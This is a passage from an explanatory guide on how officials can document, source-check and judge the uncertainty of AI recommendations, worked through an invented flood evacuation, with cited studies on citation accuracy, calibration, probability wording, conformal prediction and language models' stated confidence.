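| What must be true before I can order an evacuation? | The legal test, in plain words | Do the facts meet it? |
| Is the AI system suitable and reliable for this? | Results of tests on this river or similar ones | Are conditions like those in the tests? |
| What does the recommendation depend on? | A list of the gauges, forecasts and maps it uses | How old is each reading, and is any missing? |
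| How likely is a serious flood? | How past forecasts compared with what happened | The 30% estimate, and how sound its basis is |
| What else could I do? | A list of options, including partial evacuations | Which are still possible, and what harm might each do? |
| Does anyone disagree? | The experts to call | What do they think, and why? |
| How long can I wait? | The time needed to clear the area | What new information could arrive before then? |

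The sheet should be shorter for minor decisions. Canada's directive offers one way to do this, with four impact levels that range from minor, brief and reversible effects to very serious and permanent ones. The directive requires more review, training and senior approval at the higher levels.

In the flood example, whether the decision can be reversed depends on which option the official chooses. Residents can return after an unnecessary evacuation. Option B leaves the choice open for six hours, unless the water arrives sooner. If the official does nothing and people drown, no later decision can undo that. A recommendation to do nothing therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as a recommendation to evacuate, even though doing nothing may feel more cautious.

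Time matters too, and the Canadian levels do not account for it. The official could use the sheet in three ways:

| Situation | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Low stakes and easy to reverse, such as sending staff to watch a gauge | Are the data current? |
| High stakes, with hours to decide | Every question, with a second expert reading of the forecast |
| High stakes, with minutes to decide | Do I have the power to do this? Are any of the data known to be wrong or out of date? Does any expert object? Which mistake would be harder to undo? |

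Asking fewer questions in an emergency is consistent with the duty to inquire, which requires only reasonable steps. Advance preparation makes this easier to defend, because the official will already have seen how the system performed in tests. Officials who had time to prepare but didn't would find it harder to use the emergency as a justification.

### What to save

A good inquiry may not help the official later if nobody recorded it. In *YR v Lambeth* (2022), a London council placed a family in temporary housing outside the borough, with no evidence that it had considered how changing schools would affect the children. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the court said it would infer, without such evidence, that the council had not made the inquiries. If the flood official phones a river engineer and nobody notes the call, a court may conclude that the official never made it.

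The record should let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. It needs:

- the AI recommendation exactly as the official saw it, with the time;
- the data the system was using at that moment, since live gauge readings soon change;
- the version and settings of the system and, for a language model, the full instructions it received;
- the evidence package, including any corrections;
- the answers to the question sheet, with the names of the people who gave them;
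- the questions that nobody had time to answer;
- the decision, its time and the official's reasons, including why they rejected the other options and any dissenting advice.

The record must include the output as well as the inputs, because a language model can give different answers to the same request and the supplier may have changed the model since. Canada's directive requires departments to keep every released version of the proprietary software they use for these decisions, and to retain the right to test it for an investigation or court case. The English case *Abbott v MOD* (2026) shows why access matters. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), the court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results.

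*AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) describes the September 2026 guidance from the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. Parties who use AI in their evidence must include a short statement saying what they used it for and what checks they made, and must take responsibility for its accuracy. Applicants or planning authorities who use AI to summarise public comments must also supply the originals. Other agencies could adapt this approach. For example, a flood agency could ask each analyst who used AI for the same statement, and keep the original reports with any summary.

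Every entry needs a time, because courts judge the decision on what the official knew or should have known when making it, and generally disregard information that arrived later. American courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. An official who writes up the reasons the next morning should say so and record anything learned overnight separately.

Records also have to last. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a public inquiry, since the Iraq Inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion.

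Software can save most of this automatically, leaving the official to add a few sentences. An invented entry for the flood might read: "Ordered evacuation at 21:40. Chance of serious flood 30%; waiting would have been better only below 20%. Exit road open at 21:30. No time to check whether a partial evacuation would be enough." A court could see from the last sentence that the official had thought of a partial evacuation, and why nobody had examined it.

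## Showing where the information came from

An official who writes "chance of serious flood 30%" in the log will probably have to explain later where the 30% came from. A one-page source table shows this, with a row for each source behind the recommendation. It builds on the list of gauges, forecasts and maps that staff prepare in advance for the question sheet.

### Building a source table

Staff first list everything the recommendation depends on, including any data that the AI system used but did not display. For each source, they record:

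1. its origin, meaning the person or instrument that first recorded the fact, which may be several steps behind the document on the desk;
2. the date of the observation as well as the date of publication, and the version if the publisher revises it;
3. its coverage, including the places, times and people it leaves out;
4. who collected it, and any interest they have in the result;
5. its known faults;
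6. whether the conclusion would still stand without it.

The version of a dataset matters because official data can change after publication. *Powering Trust* (Groenendyk and Kung, 2026) lists such changes among the problems with how journalists cite government data. Recording that a source has an interest in what it reports doesn't mean that the source is wrong. For example, a weather service may face more criticism for missing a storm than for a false alarm, but an official who knows this can still use its forecast.

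The last item takes the most work. In the flood example, staff can remove one source, rerun the system and check whether the estimate stays above 20%. Below 20%, B would rank above A. If the system won't run without the source, staff can enter the lowest and highest values that source might plausibly have given. They should also remove sources together if they could fail together. Two gauges on the same power line may each seem unnecessary while the other is working, but a power cut would disable both.

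Each source also needs a label saying whether it supplies evidence, an assumption or a judgement. Evidence is what a person or instrument recorded, such as a gauge reading. An assumption is something accepted as true without checking, such as the belief that the gauge works properly. A judgement is a conclusion that a person or system has drawn, so the 30% is a judgement even though a computer produced it. ICD 203 requires American analysts to distinguish between the three, and a companion directive covers how they cite their sources.

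### The four devices in ICD 206

ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206, or ICD 206, 2015), gives analysts four ways to describe sources. The flood entries in the table are invented.

| Device | What it contains | Status | Flood example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the originator, title, date and an identifier for finding the source | Required | "1. River authority, town bridge gauge, 21:15" |
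| Appended reference citation | Background material that did not affect the conclusion, with the reason for including it | Optional | "History of the last major flood, for context" |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what makes one source more or less reliable | Required, in the text or the endnote | "Reads high when debris collects" |
| Source summary statement | The strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and which ones matter most | Strongly encouraged | "The estimate depends mainly on the rain forecast" |

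Analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgement, confidence level or alternative view depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source suitable for analysis, such as a gauge reading, if available, rather than a newspaper report of it. A description of the source can cover its age, accuracy, access to the facts, motives, possible bias and any risk of deliberate deception.

The directive also says that analysts should avoid exhaustive lists and may not add background references merely to show how much they read. These rules make sense for an evidence package too, because an official with an hour to decide could miss an important fault among sixty references.

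Other parts of ICD 206 suit intelligence work better than public decisions. In a crisis, analysts can issue a report without full sourcing and supply the rest within 30 days, but the flood official needs to know about a broken gauge before ordering an evacuation. Agencies also remove the sourcing information from any version they release to the public. An official who has to justify an evacuation in public would need to include it.

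### Citing AI output

ODNI added rules for AI in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which it signed on 2 December 2024. The standard covers public and commercially available information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and it applies to both classification models and generative AI.

The standard treats an AI tool as a source, as Pangea Research explains in its guide for analysts. Readers need enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the details to record: the tool's name, its measured performance, the origin of its training data, and the model version and relevant settings. The US Geological Survey asks its scientists to give only the tool's name and version and the date they used it.

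Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's example of a descriptor for generative AI. The example names an imaginary platform and gives the full prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could enter the same prompt but might get a different answer. The descriptor also doesn't show whether the platform's reports are usually accurate, and asking a model for citations doesn't ensure that they are genuine. A description of the tool therefore can't replace citations to the documents it used. If a language model summarises forty reports, the package should cite the model for the summary and the original reports for the facts.

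Even a complete list of documents may not explain a model's answer. Many systems search documents and then write an answer from what they find. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* points out that this shows which sources a system retrieved, but not how training data shaped the model. The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. An official can use the citations to check whether a claim is true, which is usually what matters, but not to find out why the model made it.

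### Three checks on a citation

Before a citation from a language model goes into the package, someone should ask:

1. Does the source exist? Open it and compare the title, author and date with the citation. Language models produce likely text, and a likely-looking reference may lead to a document that nobody wrote.
2. Does it support the sentence? Find the passage and compare the numbers, places, dates and strength of the claim. A forecast that the river "may" flood doesn't support a sentence saying that it "will". If the sentence makes two claims, check both.
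3. Is it independent of the other sources? Follow each source back to whoever first recorded the fact, and see whether any of them meet.

Software can do much of the work of confirming that a source exists. FirstPrinciples, which builds AI research tools, stopped having a language model write its reference lists and had an ordinary program compile them from stored records instead. This removed a major class of errors, including fabricated references and duplicate entries. The company still had to check whether the documents supported the claims. The abstract was enough for most citations, but a smaller number required the full text, typically because the claim was about a specific result or a detail of the method.

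In a November 2026 study in *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues built a system to help American residents study proposals for data centres. It combines a map with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents and public comments. The researchers asked it 21 questions and split the answers into 128 factual claims. They then used two language models to judge whether the evidence supported each claim.

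| Test | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Some retrieved evidence supports the claim | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| A source cited in the same sentence supports the claim | 89.1% | 84.4% |

At these rates, a briefing with 20 cited claims would contain two or three whose citations did not support them. Most of the bad citations that GPT-4o found were on claims supported by other retrieved evidence, which a reader who followed the link would not have found. Citations were least accurate for questions that needed only one kind of evidence, at 77.3% by GPT-4o's count, so sentences that look easy need checking too.

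The two judges differed because GPT-6-Astra was stricter. People who labelled a sample of 185 claims found 9.5% unsupported, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o and 13.5% for GPT-6-Astra. This suggests that the true error rate lies between the two judges' figures. The system did better at flagging missing evidence, which it did in 32 of the 33 cases where the researchers withheld evidence that a question needed.

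This was a small test of one system, and the researchers wrote the questions from the collection the system searched. The system ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may cite more accurately. An agency should measure the accuracy of its own system on its own documents.

### When three reports share one origin

Citations can pass the checks on existence and support and still mislead when read together. Suppose a minister's AI briefing on a border dispute says three sources confirm that a neighbouring army has moved towards the frontier. The citations lead to a newspaper article, an embassy cable and an alert from a commercial data service. All three exist and report that the army has moved.

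An analyst then traces the three reports back to their sources. The cable quotes the newspaper. The alert repeats the newspaper article and adds map coordinates, which the data service worked out from the name of a village in the text. The newspaper relied on a social media post by one lorry driver, so all three of the minister's reports depend on a single witness.

Counting one report as three can make a large difference. Suppose the minister began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the army had moved, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely if the army has moved as if it has not. One report triples the odds, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27, giving 27 to 9, or a 75% chance. Because the cable and the alert only repeat the article, the right figure is 25%.

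Some reports are partly independent. If embassy staff had telephoned the driver, they would have confirmed that the driver existed and stood by the story. That should raise the figure somewhat, but it would not have added a second witness. An analyst looking for a shared origin can start by checking for identical wording, an unusual spelling or a mistake that appears in several reports. If reports from separate origins contradict each other, the package has to set out the disagreement.

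ICS 206-01 would help here because it covers repackaged data. Pangea Research explains that the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where they are hosted and what changes the provider made when the provider is not the original source. An analyst who followed the rule would have noted that the alert came from a newspaper and that the data service added the coordinates.

AI systems can create the same problem by agreeing with each other. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues gave their chatbot two characters, an environmental advocate and a company executive, who debated each proposal. One participant took agreement between them as a sign that a claim might be true. Both characters used the same model and the same evidence, so their agreement added very little support for the claim.

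### Whether people use the sources

Officials could ignore a source table, or trust the recommendation just because the table is there. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. In the study, 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta.

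The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta.

| Theta gave | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
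| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more often with the wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta was right and showed no sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.60, p = 0.002). Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by about 6. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant (coefficient −0.83, p = 0.002), but the increase for right answers was not significant by itself.

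When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. Participants who saw both accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only the answer. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

This doesn't mean that packages should leave out explanations. Theta was right only half the time, so its mistakes had an unusually large effect on the results. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with an explanation and sources, and about 69% with sources alone. By the same calculation, sources alone work better only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time.

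Kim and colleagues found that most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source, and that people clicked in only 26% of the tasks that offered one. The sources were real and generally accurate, but when Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the links might not explain the whole difference.

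The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and nobody was accountable for the result. An official deciding on an evacuation has more reason to read the sources but less time to do so.

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as was used to build it. For each claim, participants could open two short documents beside the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

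In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect these choices, but it did affect how much people read. Of those who got no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

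Everyone in the study had access to the documents, so it can't show how people would have done without them. The participants were also paid online workers, not officials, and the higher rate of reading may partly reflect the fact-checking task. Still, the finding is a good reason to put the relevant passage beside the claim rather than behind a link, at least on the pages officials will read first.

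Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources to avoid bias and told participants that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Some participants said they found it hard to trust evidence without knowing where it came from. Others tried to guess the source, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable one. The presence of statistics is a poor guide to reliability, so the source table needs to show where each figure came from and who collected it.

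Maps and measurements should show their sources just as much as AI text should. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues asked 15 people to prepare for an imaginary public meeting about a data centre, using three versions of their system. They recorded 21 instances of checking with the full system, 12 with a simpler chatbot and 5 with only the map and documents. Some participants questioned a claim once they saw that it came from Google, yet accepted the map's figures because the figures felt "official". The group was small and the full system had several extra features, so these counts can't show which feature, if any, encouraged people to check.

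### The source table for the flood example

In the flood example, the official has a gauge reading from the town bridge, but the gauge further upstream went offline at 17:40. The AI system replaced the missing reading with its own estimate and displayed it in the same format as a measurement. Staff prepared this table at 21:15. All the details are invented.

| Source | Label | Origin and collector | Date | Coverage | Faults and interests | Does A stay first without it? |
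|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River level at the town bridge | Evidence | River authority's gauge | 21:15 today | Town centre | Reads high when debris collects | Yes |
| River level upstream | Assumption | AI system's estimate, replacing the river authority's gauge | Last real reading 17:40 | Valley above the town | Calculated from the rain forecast and the town gauge | Unclear: B ranks first at the lowest plausible level |
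| Overnight rainfall | Judgement | National weather service | Issued 18:00 | Whole river basin | Can miss local downpours; the service faces more criticism for missed storms than for false alarms | No, B ranks first |
| Map of streets likely to flood | Evidence | Surveyors hired by the council | 2019 | Whole town, except an estate built in 2022 | The council owns building land by the river | Yes |
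| Loss figures for A, B and C | Judgement | Emergency planning staff | January this year | These three options only | The same staff would have to run an evacuation | No ranking is possible |

The forecast affects the 30% twice, because the system also used it to estimate the upstream level. If the forecast is too high, the upstream figure will probably be too high as well. An official who saw only the system's display might think that a measured high river and a forecast of heavy rain supported each other, when part of the agreement comes from the forecast itself.

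A source summary statement above the table could read: "The 30% depends mainly on the 18:00 rain forecast. The upstream gauge has been offline since 17:40, so its figure is an estimate that uses the same forecast. Someone could drive to the upstream bridge and read the level by hand in 40 minutes."

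## Stating how uncertain the recommendation is

The source table shows that the 30% in the flood example depends mainly on one rain forecast and on an estimate used in place of a broken gauge's reading. The official also needs to know how far wrong the 30% might be, and whether an error of that size would change which option is best.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

An estimate can be uncertain for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. The flood details are invented.

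| Kind of uncertainty | In the flood example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | The storm could still pass to either side of the valley | Waiting |
| Error in the model | The system may be poor at turning rainfall into river levels | Comparing its past forecasts with what happened |
| Missing data | The upstream gauge has been offline since 17:40 | Reading the level by hand, which takes 40 minutes |
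| Use outside the conditions tested | The developers may have tested the system only on wide lowland rivers, and this valley is steep | Tests on similar rivers, which nobody can run tonight |

Statisticians call the chance of the event "aleatoric" uncertainty and uncertainty from limited knowledge "epistemic". In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) explain that the distinction helps people decide whether to collect more data. If the system has every reading it needs and still gives 30%, the official can only act or wait, but if the 30% depends on a guess about the upstream river, sending someone to look may be worthwhile.

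A single percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a system can't easily learn to report the difference. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Developers can train a model to give good probabilities by scoring its forecasts against what happened. They can't do the same for its estimate of how wrong those probabilities are, because nobody observes the true chance of a flood on a particular night, only whether it flooded. Some statistical models produce a range of probabilities, but the range depends partly on assumptions that people chose at the start. Staff therefore have to get much of this information from outside the system, beginning with its past forecasts.

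### Checking calibration

A forecasting system is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The outcome of one night can't show whether the system is calibrated, because both a flood and a dry night are consistent with a 30% chance.

Suppose staff check 200 past forecasts of 30% and find that serious floods followed 40 of them. If the system were calibrated, floods would have followed about 60. The observed rate was 20%, which is the break-even probability for A and B, so evacuating now no longer has an advantage.

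| Chance of a serious flood | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Expected loss of C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.30 | 1.93 | 3.00 | B |
| 20% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.00 | A and B tie |
| 30% | 2.60 | 3.35 | 6.00 | A |
| 45% | 2.90 | 4.78 | 9.00 | A |

The 20% is an estimate. If the 200 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 26%. The record is strong evidence that 30% is too high, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below the break-even point. The interval would be wider if several of the forecasts were made during one storm, because those cases would not be independent.

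Staff could correct the system's estimate by reading 30% as 20%, as long as nobody has changed the system since the 200 cases were recorded. They would also have to ask where those cases came from. No single town has that many, so the record would have to combine cases from many rivers, and estimates that are too high on average could still be too low in steep valleys.

Calibration alone is also not enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, if a fifth of storms cause a serious flood, a system that predicts a 20% chance of one before every storm is calibrated but doesn't help officials decide when to evacuate.

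The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each forecast, staff subtract the result (1 for a flood, 0 for none) from the probability and square the difference, then average the squares. A perfect score is zero. For the 200 past cases, forecasts of 30% score 0.17, and forecasts of 20% would have scored 0.16. The scores differ by only 0.01, but changing the forecast from 30% to 20% turns a clear preference for A into a tie, so an official can't tell from the score alone whether an error matters. The package should give the past forecasts and outcomes in plain numbers.

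A calibrated probability also reflects only the data the system had. Hullman and colleagues show that someone with important extra information can make a worse decision by accepting the system's figure unchanged. If the official has just heard that debris is blocking the town bridge, and the system has no data on debris, 30% is no longer the right figure for that official, even if the system's record is excellent.

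### When the range crosses the break-even point

Many agencies won't have a useful record of past forecasts, but they can still rerun the system with different inputs, as they did for the source table. With the lowest and highest plausible values for the upstream river and the rainfall, the flood estimate ranges from 15% to 45%. B is better than A at 15% (1.93 against 2.30), but A is much better than B at 45% (2.90 against 4.78).

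Even with this range, the official has a basis for choosing. If the official thinks 15% and 45% are equally likely to be right, the average is 30% and A still has the lower expected loss, at 2.6. The range is useful because it shows that better information could change the decision.

Hullman and colleagues measure the value of information as the difference between the expected loss with it and without it. Suppose a reading at the upstream bridge would show for certain whether the right figure is 15% or 45%. The official would then choose B in one case and A in the other, for an average loss of about 2.41. Evacuating immediately has an expected loss of 2.6, so the reading would reduce expected harm by about 0.19 units. The reading is worth taking only if the 40-minute delay would do less harm than that. The official could also start preparing while someone drives to the bridge.

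Staff should say how they produced a range. This one covers missing data and an uncertain forecast, but because it came from rerunning the same system, it doesn't account for faults in that system or for how it performs in a valley unlike those in the tests. If the range had been 25% to 45%, A would have been better across the whole range, and the official would not have needed the exact figure.

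### Separating probability from confidence

British intelligence assessments state analytic confidence, which is how sound the basis for a judgement is, separately from probability. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts rate this confidence as high, moderate or low after considering three categories. The table applies those categories to the flood.

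| Category | What analysts consider | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Information base | The information and sources behind the judgement | One gauge is offline, and the rain forecast is more than three hours old |
| Analytical rigour | How they examined the information | Staff tested high and low inputs, but no second expert has read the forecast |
| Complexity and volatility | How the subject affects the assessment, including how fast it is changing | The river can rise quickly |

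Staff would probably rate their confidence as low, but that doesn't mean a flood is unlikely. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and have little confidence in a 50% estimate for a river that nobody has measured.

Each rating has a supporting statement that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, how analysts could increase their confidence. This statement is probably more useful than the rating. A "low" rating could reflect a broken gauge or an untested model, and only the gauge problem can be remedied in 40 minutes. In their review, Dreslin and Baweja also conclude that people benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain, not just that it is.

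American experience shows how easily readers confuse confidence with likelihood. ODNI's standards for analysts forbid putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A research paper that ODNI (2024) released, with information up to April 2019, traces the rule to complaints from senior readers about sentences that mixed the two. In 2013 a senior ODNI official told analysts to separate them in the most important reports, and the rule entered the wider standards in 2015. The paper found that the confusion continued.

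Similar facts affect judgements of both probability and confidence, which the paper calls "separate but not separable". In its example of two imaginary countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and express low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. The paper also reports that agencies used different criteria for confidence ratings, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. It asks readers whether the agencies should improve the ratings, replace them or leave them alone.

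Britain's shared categories deal with some of these problems, but officials could still count the same weakness twice. In the flood example, the broken gauge has already widened the range to 15–45%. An official who sees "low confidence" might also lower the 30% estimate, although the missing reading is as likely to have been high as low. Whoever writes the supporting statement should therefore say whether the range already accounts for the weakness.

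### The same words on two scales

Intelligence analysts often express probability in words. The UK government says that numbers could make intelligence judgements look too precise, since most don't come from quantitative data. The UK and the United States each publish a scale that gives the words approximate meanings, but the scales differ.

| British term | British range | American range | American term |
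|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | 1–5% | Almost no chance, or remote |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% | Unlikely, or improbable |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 55–80% | Likely, or probable |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 80–95% | Very likely, or highly probable |
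| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | 95–99% | Almost certain, or nearly certain |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale of probability terms and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Officials from the two countries could therefore think their analysts disagreed when both had given the same estimate. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so no term covers an estimate of 22%. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

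The flood estimate of 30% is "unlikely" on both scales, and an official who reads that a serious flood is unlikely may not expect a recommendation to evacuate. The recommendation still makes sense, because doing nothing has a loss of 20 if the flood comes. On the American scale, "unlikely" also covers everything from 20%, where A and B tie, to 45%, where A has a large advantage. When an AI system calculates a percentage, staff have no reason to replace it with a word.

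### Words, numbers or both

Experiments support giving the number beside the word. In 2019, Wintle and colleagues tested the American terms online with 924 people, who saw the official ranges in brackets, in a pop-up, in a separate table, or not at all. When the ranges were in brackets, participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they saw only words. The pop-up and the table gave no substantial improvement, so publishing a scale is not enough, even if readers can reach it with one click.

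Climate reports have a similar problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, uses its own scale of terms for probability. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues examined how members of the public understood these terms, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People given only the words chose probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. People who also saw numerical ranges came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms. The same pattern appeared across the samples, and the ranges made interpretations more alike across languages.

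These studies tested understanding, but officials also have to make decisions. In three experiments that Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2012, participants ran a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both. Participants who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice with the probability produced the best results.

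The salting task resembles the flood decision because in both, precautions can be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is well below 50%. Its results also suggest that a recommendation on its own may achieve little, even when it is sound. But participants made many low-stakes decisions and saw the results, whereas the flood official may make only one decision.

Dreslin and Baweja report that a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues compared probability words with visual displays. Intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences between the words, but their answers were inconsistent in both formats. A number in brackets helps readers understand what the analyst means, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make consistent judgements about what to do.

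For the flood, staff could write, "A serious flood tonight is unlikely (30%; plausible range 15–45%). B is better than A if the probability is below 20%." A separate line could read, "Analytic confidence is low. The range allows for the upstream gauge being offline, but not for our uncertainty about whether the system works in steep valleys."

### Conformal prediction

Some AI systems give a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such sets, because it works with almost any model and comes with a mathematical guarantee. In an invented version of the flood forecast, the system gives a 20% chance of no flood, 50% of a minor flood and 30% of a serious one. Staff want sets that contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. They can use the common "split" method:

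1. Collect past cases that the developers did not use to train the system, with their outcomes. Here there are 99.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system had assigned to what actually happened. A high score means that the outcome surprised the system.
3. Put the scores in order and find the threshold. Its position is 90% of one more than the number of cases, rounded up, so with 99 cases it is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.75.
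4. Calculate the same kind of score for each possible outcome tonight. No flood scores 0.80, a minor flood 0.50 and a serious flood 0.70.
5. Keep every outcome that scores no more than the threshold. The set is "minor flood or serious flood".

The method works because tonight's case should be no different in kind from the other 99. If so, the score for tonight's true outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set will include the true outcome. This guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities tend to produce large, unhelpful sets.

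The cases must be "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. New flood defences, a changing climate or a broken gauge could violate this condition. Some versions of the method give certain cases more weight or adjust the threshold as results arrive, but they need either knowledge of what has changed or a steady supply of outcomes.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over many possible samples of past cases and many new nights, not the chance that tonight's set is right. Suppose nine nights in ten are ordinary, and the sets contain the true outcome on 95% of them. The other nights are dangerous, and the sets contain the true outcome on only 45% of them. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but the sets miss the true outcome on more than half of the dangerous nights, which matter most to the official.

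No method can guarantee 90% for each individual case without further assumptions. Developers can aim for 90% within chosen groups, such as steep valleys or nights with heavy rain, but they need more data. The sample size also affects how close the long-run rate that staff actually get comes to 90%. With 99 past cases, it will typically be within about three percentage points.

Hullman and colleagues mainly object that nobody has shown how a person should use one of these sets to make a decision. A calibrated probability can go directly into the expected-loss calculation, but the set "minor flood or serious flood" doesn't show which outcome is more likely. In an earlier experiment, some people made their own judgement and then checked whether it was in the set, while others first used the set to narrow down the possibilities.

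A clear rule for a cautious decision-maker is to choose the option whose worst result within the set is least bad. With the invented set, the worst losses are 4 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C, so the rule selects A. But if the system lowered the chance of a serious flood to 24%, a serious flood would score 0.76 and drop out of the set. The rule would then select C, because doing nothing has no loss without a serious flood. Yet at 24%, C has the highest expected loss of the three (4.8, against 2.5 for A), so a rare disaster can be worth preparing for even when a 90% set leaves it out.

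Another objection is that people read too much into the guarantee. Some published medical studies have wrongly described these sets as measuring the uncertainty for an individual patient. The guarantee also doesn't account for information the official has but the model lacks. And the measured benefits have been modest. In one image-labelling experiment that Hullman and colleagues cite, sets improved people's accuracy by four percentage points over a simpler display in the conditions where sets helped most.

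Hullman and colleagues don't reject the method. A large set is a simple warning that the prediction is uncertain, and seeing several possibilities may stop people fixating on one. The method could suit a team that has to identify a leaking chemical from hundreds of candidates, since a list of three would be enough to decide what protective equipment to bring. A probability and its past record serve the flood official better.

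### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

A minister who receives a briefing from a language model can ask how sure it is, and the model will reply with a figure such as 90%. Older research gives good reason to doubt such figures. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which reviews that research, reports that they mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are usually multiples of five. When a model lists several possible answers with a confidence for each, the figures often add up to more than 100%. This may be partly because developers' tests usually mark answers as either right or wrong, so a guess scores better on average than "I don't know".

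A model's size affects how useful its stated confidence is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers to protect secret data should probably ignore the confidence it reports.

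Larger models can do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability for every answer. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

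Larger models had better scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave their answers to these a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly from four options, so their confidence showed that they were guessing. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since, or to briefings, which rarely offer four options.

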